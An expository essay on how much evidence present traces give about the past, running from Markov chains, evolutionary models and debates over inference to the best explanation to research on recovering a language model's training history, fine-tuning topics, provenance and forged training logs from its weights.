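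Strong evidence for a past state doesn't always make that state probable. If only 1% of such systems started in state 0, finding one in state 0 today would raise the probability that it started there to 33%.

Now suppose that the system changes in steps, and that at each step it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. After n steps, the difference that the starting state makes is

P(1 now | 1 at the start) − P(1 now | 0 at the start) = (0.9 − 0.1)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

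The differences multiply because each state screens off the ones before it, just as we multiplied 0.7 × 0.7 for the reward and the goblins. In the table, we assume that the two starting states are equally probable. The last column gives the mutual information, which is how much knowing the present state reduces our uncertainty about the starting state, on average.

| Steps | Difference made by the starting state | Chance that the present state matches it | Strength of the evidence (ratio) | Information in bits |
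|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 9.0 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 1.2 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 51% | 1.02 | 0.0001 |

If a ratio of 8 counts as strong evidence, the evidence is strong after one step but weak after two, when the ratio is 4.6. After 20 steps, the present state provides almost no evidence of how the system started.

Sober and Steel point out that the same thing happens in a large class of systems. Information about the past falls towards zero, at an exponential rate, if the probabilities of change stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, the system doesn't move in a fixed cycle, and each state screens off the system's earlier history. A second theorem, the data processing inequality, covers any chain in which a distal cause D affects a proximate cause P, P affects an outcome E, and P screens off D from E. If I stands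 for mutual information, then

I(E; D) ≤ I(E; P) and I(E; D) ≤ I(P; D)

So the outcome can't provide more information about the distal cause than the proximate cause does. Once a step in the chain loses information about the distal cause, no later step can restore it.

In a single chain like the one in the table, today's state provides as much information about the state ten steps ahead as about the state ten steps ago. The advantage that Cleland describes in inferring the past comes from events with many effects. Suppose the starting state leaves 100 separate traces, and each then changes independently for ten steps. Someone who goes with the majority will identify the starting state about 86% of the time, compared with 55% for a single trace. With 1,000 traces, they will almost never be wrong. But after 20 steps, even with 1,000 traces, they will be right only about 64% of the time. Cleland's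 optimism and Turner's doubts can therefore both be justified, depending on how many traces an event leaves and how quickly they change.

The traces must also be independent. If all 1,000 branched off from a single chain at the ninth step, they could at best show the chain's state at that step, which matches the starting state only 57% of the time. In evolution, extra descendants serve as extra traces. Sober and Steel note that an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with only two.

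The shape of the family tree also affects how much information descendants provide about their ancestor. For a symmetrical process with two states, descendants that all branch directly from the ancestor provide more information than the same number that branch off in stages. This does not always hold for processes with five or more states.

Fossils don't remove the problem. A fossil may come from an extinct relative of living species rather than their ancestor. It usually preserves hard parts such as bone, but not behaviour or molecules. Fossils also decay, so they can lose information just as a living lineage can.

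### Which processes preserve the past

Some processes erase the past faster than others. Sober and Steel compare them using a model of a fixed-size population in which every individual has either trait A or trait B. At each moment, one individual copies itself and one dies. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over permanently. The trait that started out more common is more likely to take over, so the present provides some information about the past however much time has gone by.

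Suppose that everyone in the population now has trait A. How strongly does this favour the hypothesis that i individuals had it at the start over the hypothesis that only j did? If neither trait is useful and chance alone decides who reproduces, which biologists call drift, the ratio is i/j. With selection it is

(1 − cⁱ) / (1 − cʲ)

where c is below 1 if selection favours A and above 1 if it favours B. Selection can also favour whichever trait is rarer at the time, or whichever is more common. The table uses Sober and Steel's formulas to compare 50 initial carriers of A with 10, in a population of 100. In the last two rows, the fitness of each trait is proportional to how common it is or to how common the other trait is.

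| Process | Ratio in favour of 50 carriers over 10 |
|---|---|
| Selection against A (c = 1.1) | 73 |
| Drift | 5 |
| Selection for A (c = 0.9) | 1.5 |
| Selection for the more common trait | over 10¹⁷ |
| Selection for the rarer trait | barely above 1 |

A useful trait can become universal from almost any starting frequency, so finding it everywhere reveals little about how common it was at first. A harmful trait would probably have died out if it had started out rare, so finding it everywhere suggests that it started out common. Charles Darwin similarly argued that useless or harmful similarities between species are much better evidence of common ancestry than useful ones. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help any animal to swim, so they are weak evidence that whales and fish inherited them from a common ancestor.

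Selection for the more common trait preserves information about a population's starting state because it amplifies an early lead. Selection for the rarer trait destroys that information. In R. A. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, for example, the population returns to equal numbers of males and females whatever ratio it started with, so today's ratio provides little or no evidence about the starting one.

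Information about the past can also be lost in a deterministic process. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up in the same place at the bottom. As Sober and Steel point out, Laplace's demon could work out the past only if different pasts led to different presents, which determinism alone does not guarantee. If different pasts lead to the same present, even a perfect description of the present state leaves several possible pasts.

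### Whether explaining the traces is further evidence

Historical scientists, according to Cleland, accept hypotheses for their power to explain the evidence. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Some of its supporters think that a hypothesis becomes more credible because it would explain the traces, over and above any support that the traces already give it. William Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, reject this. Let C be a hypothesis about the cause, T the traces, and X the fact that C would explain T if both were true. They argue that the traces screen off X from C:

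P(C | T, X) = P(C | T)

Their example is smoking. Suppose that 60% of people who develop lung cancer after the age of 50 had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes by then. (The percentage is invented.) If all we know about Joe is that he developed lung cancer after 50, the probability that he had smoked that much is 60%. We then learn that smoking causes lung cancer, so his smoking would explain his illness. The percentage hasn't changed, so our estimate should stay at 60%.

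Fisher once suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but the estimate would still be 60%. Roche and Sober agree that other evidence can distinguish the two hypotheses. Persuading people to stop smoking should reduce the number of cancer cases if smoking causes cancer, but not if Fisher's gene is responsible.

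They don't claim that screened-off facts are always irrelevant, only that X adds nothing for someone who already has T.

McCain and Poston, in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, reply that an explanation can make a probability more resilient, meaning less likely to change when new evidence arrives. Suppose two people give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. One has seen five heads in ten tosses, and the other understands how the coin's symmetry produces that chance. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the first person has more reason to revise the estimate. Roche and Sober point out in *Explanatoriness and evidence* that McCain and Poston accept the equation itself in the smoking case. Resilience is relevant to how firmly to hold a probability, but not to how high the probability should be.

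Marc Lange tried to find cases in which the equation fails. In one, a thief has stolen a jewel from a safe, and the police find a single blond hair inside. Jones, one of several suspects, is blond. Lange argues that the police should become more confident that Jones is guilty if they learn that his guilt would explain the hair, because this rules out the possibility that Jones is the thief but the hair came from someone else.

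Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, answer that Jones is guilty in that possibility too, so ruling it out could just as well make guilt less probable. Suppose the police think there is a 20% chance that Jones is the thief and the hair is his, and a 20% chance that he is the thief and the hair isn't his, so the probability of guilt is 40%. If they rule out only the second possibility, the probability of guilt falls to 0.2/0.8, or 25%. It would rise only if the explanatory fact also ruled out enough of the possibilities in which Jones is innocent, and Roche and Sober think Lange has not shown that it does.

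They concede that the equation can fail in some realistic cases, but claim that it holds in many realistic cases where people have data on frequencies, as with smoking. Lange (2020), in *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, replies that their argument works only against a particular conception of inference to the best explanation. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, still maintains that explanatoriness has a special role in confirming hypotheses.

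Roche and Sober's 2019 paper also gives an example that bears on Cleland's preference for common causes. A patient has a rash across the face and pleuritis, an inflammation around the lungs. Lupus would explain both symptoms, but so would flu and Bloom's disease together, since flu can cause pleuritis and Bloom's disease can cause the rash. Lupus is the more unified explanation. But suppose 9% of people with both symptoms have lupus and another 9% have both flu and Bloom's disease. A doctor who knows these figures and nothing else about the patient has no reason to prefer lupus.

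Cleland would probably say that we should prefer common-cause explanations because events usually have many effects. This claim is about how often different causal patterns occur in nature, so it can guide an estimate until someone has better figures, which should then take priority.

We have no table of mass extinctions and their causes, so the argument from frequencies doesn't apply directly to the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. But we can restate the case for an impact without giving explanation any extra weight. High levels of iridium and fractured quartz are much more probable if a meteorite struck than if none did. We think so because we know what meteorites contain and what impacts do to rock, and those same facts are why an impact would explain the traces. Causal knowledge therefore matters a great deal in judging how probable the traces are under each hypothesis, but we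 shouldn't count it again as a separate reason to believe in the impact.

### Good explanations that nobody can recover

The lupus example also shows that a cause can explain a trace well and still be improbable given that trace. In Roche and Sober's invented figures, 89% of people with lupus have both symptoms, compared with 5% of people in general. Lupus makes the symptoms 18 times as probable, so if the patient has it, it explains them well. The symptoms also make lupus 18 times as probable, because the ratio is the same in both directions. But only 0.5% of people have lupus, so the symptoms raise the patient's probability of having it to only 9%.

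In another version, lupus always causes both symptoms, and so does the combination of flu and Bloom's disease, which is as common as lupus. Given the symptoms, each explanation has a probability of about 49%, even though either would have made the symptoms certain. A blood test might show which the patient has. For an event in the distant past, every trace that could distinguish it from the alternatives may be gone. The event would still explain the traces that remain, but nobody could infer from them that it had happened.

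## What trained weights reveal about their training

A network's final weights are a trace of its training, much as a layer of iridium is a trace of an impact. Outsiders often have little other evidence, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. In the worked example, someone who knows that the weights are w1 can be 82% sure that training used the reward for creature words, but only because the example gives how often each kind of training leads to w1. Nobody has such figures for real models, so researchers have trained models in known ways and tested how much an examiner can work out about that training.

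### When a model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for signs of the order in which a model had learned things. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They divided the aliases into six groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on one group after another. Then they asked the finished model what each alias meant and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. They averaged the activations for each group and plotted the averages in a suitable plane. The six points fell roughly on a straight line, in the order of training.

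The pattern also held for individual aliases. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to tell whether an alias came from the first group or the last. It was right more than 90% of the time on aliases it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained the model for another 30 passes through all six groups mixed together, which did nothing to preserve the original order. New probes were still right about 63% of the time, so some information about that order remained.

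An examiner can do this with the finished model, without any earlier checkpoint. But the examiner has to train the probe on aliases whose place in the order is already known, and so needs part of the training record to recover the rest.

It is also unclear what exactly the activations record. Training the model on an early group again moved that group to the recent end of the line, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of the usual five moved it in the same direction. A group used often but long ago could therefore look like one used briefly and recently. Single examples left much weaker traces than groups did. When every alias appeared in two stages of training, with different questions in each, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that weak signal. None of the models had more than 8 billion weights, and nobody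 knows whether a model trained from scratch would keep a similar record.

### What a model was fine-tuned on

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. An examiner who has both versions can compare them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 of these on false facts, for example about baking cakes. Other researchers had trained the rest, some on bad medical advice. They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They then found the words this average most resembled, and added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. For the cake model, the words included "culinary",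 and adding the average made the model produce baking manuals in reply to unrelated requests.

The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask the models five questions. The agent identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method requires the earlier version of the model but none of the training data.

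The traces were strong partly because the fine-tuning was narrow. They weakened sharply when the researchers mixed even one part unrelated text with ten parts fine-tuning data, and broad training in how to chat left almost no traces. OpenAI's reward for creature words was one small part of a much broader process, so this method might well have missed it.

Another limit is that what a model learned may not reveal what its training data were about. Developers trained one of the 33 models only on sequences of numbers generated by another model that had a preference for cats, and the trained model picked up that preference. The agent correctly identified the preference, but anyone who inferred from it that the training data were about cats would have been wrong.

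A later method works better on mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next word or word fragment, and count which ones fine-tuning boosts most often. This method found more relevant words than the earlier one at every mixture they tried, including two parts of unrelated text to one part of fine-tuning data. It also found more than a third of the biases planted in a set of models. It needs the original model's outputs, but neither model's weights. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cakes and computer code, the boosted words formed one cluster about baking, another about code, and a third made up almost entirely of fragments in capital letters. The fragments in the third cluster came from the headings of the training documents, so the method had also recovered a detail of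 the data's format that nobody had meant to teach.

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of each kind of data the fine-tuning used. It simulates a series of checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. At each checkpoint, it measures how strongly training on sample texts of each kind would push the model towards its final weights. A small network, trained on mixtures the researchers made themselves, converts these measurements into estimated shares.

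They tested the method on 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets. The estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The GPT-2 result is only a modest improvement on the 15.4-point error from assuming equal shares. Oddly, real checkpoints gave worse estimates than the imaginary ones. The examiner needs the original model and labelled samples from the same source as the training data, but not the training data themselves.

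Without the original model, an examiner needs something else to compare the fine-tuned model with. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, a 2026 paper on recovering a model's training topic, sets out a design for a classifier that takes only the fine-tuned model as input. The classifier is first trained on other models with known topics and the same starting point and training recipe, so the method still depends on knowing how similar models were trained.

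### Whose model it is

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for a developer who suspects that a rival is selling a modified copy of its published model. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written on again, with the older writing still faintly visible. Similarly, later training weakens a language model's memory of earlier text without entirely removing it, and the model tends to give slightly higher probabilities to passages it was trained on more recently.

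The test depends on the developer having shuffled the training data. An independently trained model should show no tendency to favour passages that came late in the developer's random order. If the rival's model does favour them, it probably descends from the developer's. The correlation between a passage's position in that order and how strongly the model favours it is typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but testing many passages can make it detectable. With n passages, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n. For a million passages that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten times the size expected by chance.

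The researchers tested more than 40 models derived from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would have had a probability of roughly one in a hundred million or less if the models were unrelated. The examiner needs the original training data in the order it was used and the probabilities the suspect model gives to text, but not the model's weights. If the examiner has only text that the suspect model wrote, the test needs several hundred thousand words or word fragments, unless the developer repeats the last part of the original training with the data in new orders.

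The test can also correct written records. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues found overwhelming evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that its developers had used the version with duplicates. The error matters because researchers often use this model to study how training works.

### Substitute data and forged records

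In each of these experiments, the examiner asked a narrow question or chose among a limited set of answers. Reconstructing the training data is much harder. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start from a model's original and fine-tuned weights and search a large public collection for documents that would produce a similar change. A model trained on the selected documents to sort news stories by topic was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and a benchmark of 88%. The method works even when the collection contains none of the real training data, so the documents it finds are substitutes that would have had a similar effect.

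A dishonest developer could exploit such substitutes. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and after a person's request a developer may want to show that its model no longer depends on that person's data. It could produce a training log, which lists the checkpoints and the batch of examples used between each one and the next. A verifier would repeat each step and check that the result lies within some small distance ε of the next checkpoint. Thudi, Jia and colleagues pointed out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the developer could keep the old checkpoints and replace every batch containing the person's data with one that has nearly the same effect. They called this forging.

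Forging is possible because each step follows the average of the changes that the examples in a batch call for. If the examples come independently from the same source, the averages for large batches are all close to the same value. When σ² is the variance for a single example and b is the batch size, the probability that a batch's average is at least ε away from the expected value is at most

σ² / (bε²)

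With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two large batches can therefore have nearly the same effect even if they share no examples.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They generated many random batches without the unwanted image and chose the one whose update was closest to the original step. With batches of 1,000, the error was about one part in a million. They concluded that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that a developer did not use a certain example, and that someone has to oversee the training itself. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies the same idea to developers who want to deny that a person's data were in the training set.

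But a forged log shows only that each step, taken separately, could have come from other data. A full run on the substitute data might still have ended with different weights, because small differences at one step can grow over later ones. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that the difference stays small if, among other conditions, the objective is shaped like a single smooth bowl and the steps are short enough. The objective for a large neural network usually has a much more complicated shape.

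### How exact a forgery can be

Whether a forgery succeeds depends on how much error the verifier accepts. Even genuine logs contain some error, because a processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it repeats a step, which changes the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this noise in four small networks. At standard precision it was never more than about one part in a million. When existing forgery methods had to replace every example in a batch, they produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the noise. When they had to replace only one, the errors varied widely and sometimes came close to the noise. A verifier who has measured the noise can therefore detect most of these forgeries, although the threshold is hard to set without knowing what hardware the developer used.

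They also asked whether an exact match is possible in principle. They proved that it isn't for batches of one, at least in a simple type of network where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, because no two different labelled examples produce the same change to the weights. Exact matches can exist for larger batches. Suppose a batch has b images with d pixels each, and the network's first layer has m neurons. The forger can adjust db pixel values. The step stays the same if the adjustments leave every first-layer neuron's response to every image unchanged, which takes mb equations, and also leave the change to the first layer's weights unchanged, which takes md more. If db is greater than m(b + d), there are more unknowns than equations and infinitely many solutions.

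A batch of 32 digit images with 784 pixels each has 25,088 pixel values, which must satisfy only 6,528 equations if the layer has 8 neurons. Suliman and colleagues constructed a forged batch for a network of this size, with an error of about one part in ten million. With 100 neurons there would be 81,600 equations, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The solutions also may not be real images, because a pixel value in an ordinary image file must be a whole number from 0 to 255. Nobody knows an efficient way to find solutions that meet this condition, and the researchers suspect none exists.

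Other results also suggest that exact forgeries are rare. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step provably could not have come from different data, and they held at every checkpoint in its experiments. As Suliman and colleagues note, though, that analysis covers only forgeries that reuse other examples from the same dataset. Dixit and colleagues consider all possible examples and calculate what share of them would match a given step to within ε. Under fairly mild assumptions, this share shrinks at least as fast as

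ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r, which is smaller than d, depends on the model. If d − r is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes a match ten billion times rarer. A forger would have to use highly unusual data, which an auditor might notice.

### What a perfect reader could not know

These results favour an auditor who has the checkpoints before and after each step. Someone with only the final weights is in a weaker position, because two entirely different training runs might produce the same weights. According to Suliman and colleagues, it is an open question whether anyone could construct two such runs in which every step is honest and of ordinary size.

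Such coincidences must exist, however, if we allow any training text at all. The largest models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested had 12 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, there are at most 2 to the power of 192 billion possible sets of weights. The developers trained these models on at least 300 billion words or word fragments, and even a language with only two words would have 2 to the power of 300 billion texts of that length. For any fixed training procedure, then, many different texts must lead to the same weights, so the weights alone cannot determine the text. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, though, so the argument doesn't show that two sensible datasets ever produce the same large model.

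Suppose that someone could overcome the practical difficulty of interpreting billions of weights and draw every conclusion about training that they support. For two possible histories, h and h′, this perfect reader's relative confidence would be

P(h | w) / P(h′ | w) = [P(w | h) / P(w | h′)] × [P(h) / P(h′)]

If both histories always lead to w, the first ratio on the right is 1, and reading the weights doesn't change the odds. For example, the model with one weight ends at 2 whether its data were {1, 3} or {2, 2}. If developers use {1, 3} three times as often as {2, 2}, the reader should be 75% confident that they used it this time, but that confidence comes entirely from knowing the developers' habits.

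The reader can be certain of anything that all the possible histories have in common. Every pair of numbers that leads to a weight of 2 has a mean of 2, so the reader knows the mean without knowing the numbers. This is why the experiments could succeed even though many histories can produce the same weights. Models trained on thousands of different texts about cakes may all show that the texts were about cakes.

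An examiner needs evidence beyond the weights to distinguish between training histories that lead to the same weights. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend that developers record hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data order and checksums of the optimizer's stored averages. If someone outside the company holds these records from the start, the developer can't easily replace them with forgeries later.

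### When history becomes evidence again

Real examiners are far from being perfect readers, and this changes what the training history can tell them about behaviour. Suppose that an investigator has an instrument that gives a noisy reading of the weights. It reports a certain pattern, o, for 80% of networks with w1 and for 30% of those with w0:

P(o | w1) = 0.8 and P(o | w0) = 0.3

Suppose also that the reading depends only on the weights and not directly on the training or the behaviour. In the thousand networks of the worked example, the instrument would report o for 575. Of these, 375 had the reward for creature words, and 96% of those 375 have w1. The other 200 did not have the reward, and only 40% of them have w1. The same reading is therefore much better evidence of w1 in a network that had the reward. The probability of a goblin follows from these percentages:

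P(b | o, h1) = 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.77

P(b | o, h0) = 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.38

So an investigator who has the noisy reading should still want to see the training records. They change the probability of a goblin a great deal, because the reading, unlike the weights, does not screen off the training. The table covers other kinds of evidence. The accurate instrument reports its pattern for 99% of networks with w1 and 1% of those with w0.

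| What the investigator knows about the weights | Probability of a goblin with the reward | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 24% |
| The noisy instrument does not report o | 60% | 15% |
| The noisy instrument reports o | 77% | 38% |
| The accurate instrument reports its pattern | 80% | 77% |
| The weights are w1 | 80% | 80% |

The training records matter less as the instrument improves, but they stop mattering only when the investigator knows the weights for certain. They matter a good deal when the noisy instrument does not report o. An investigator who concluded from that result that the network had w0 would expect a goblin 10% of the time, but the true figure is 60% for networks with that result that were trained with the reward.

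The training records help here only as evidence of which weights the network probably has, and anything else that indicated the weights equally well would help as much. Suppose that the developers put the word "nerdy" in the file name of every network that had the reward, and of no others. An investigator who has seen o and knows nothing about the training should give a goblin a probability of 64%. Reading "nerdy" in the file name raises this to 77%, exactly as reading the training records would, but the file name does not cause the network to mention goblins. It is only a symptom, like a barometer reading. A better way of measuring the weights would make both the name and the records unnecessary as evidence, but the reward would still have helped produce the goblins.
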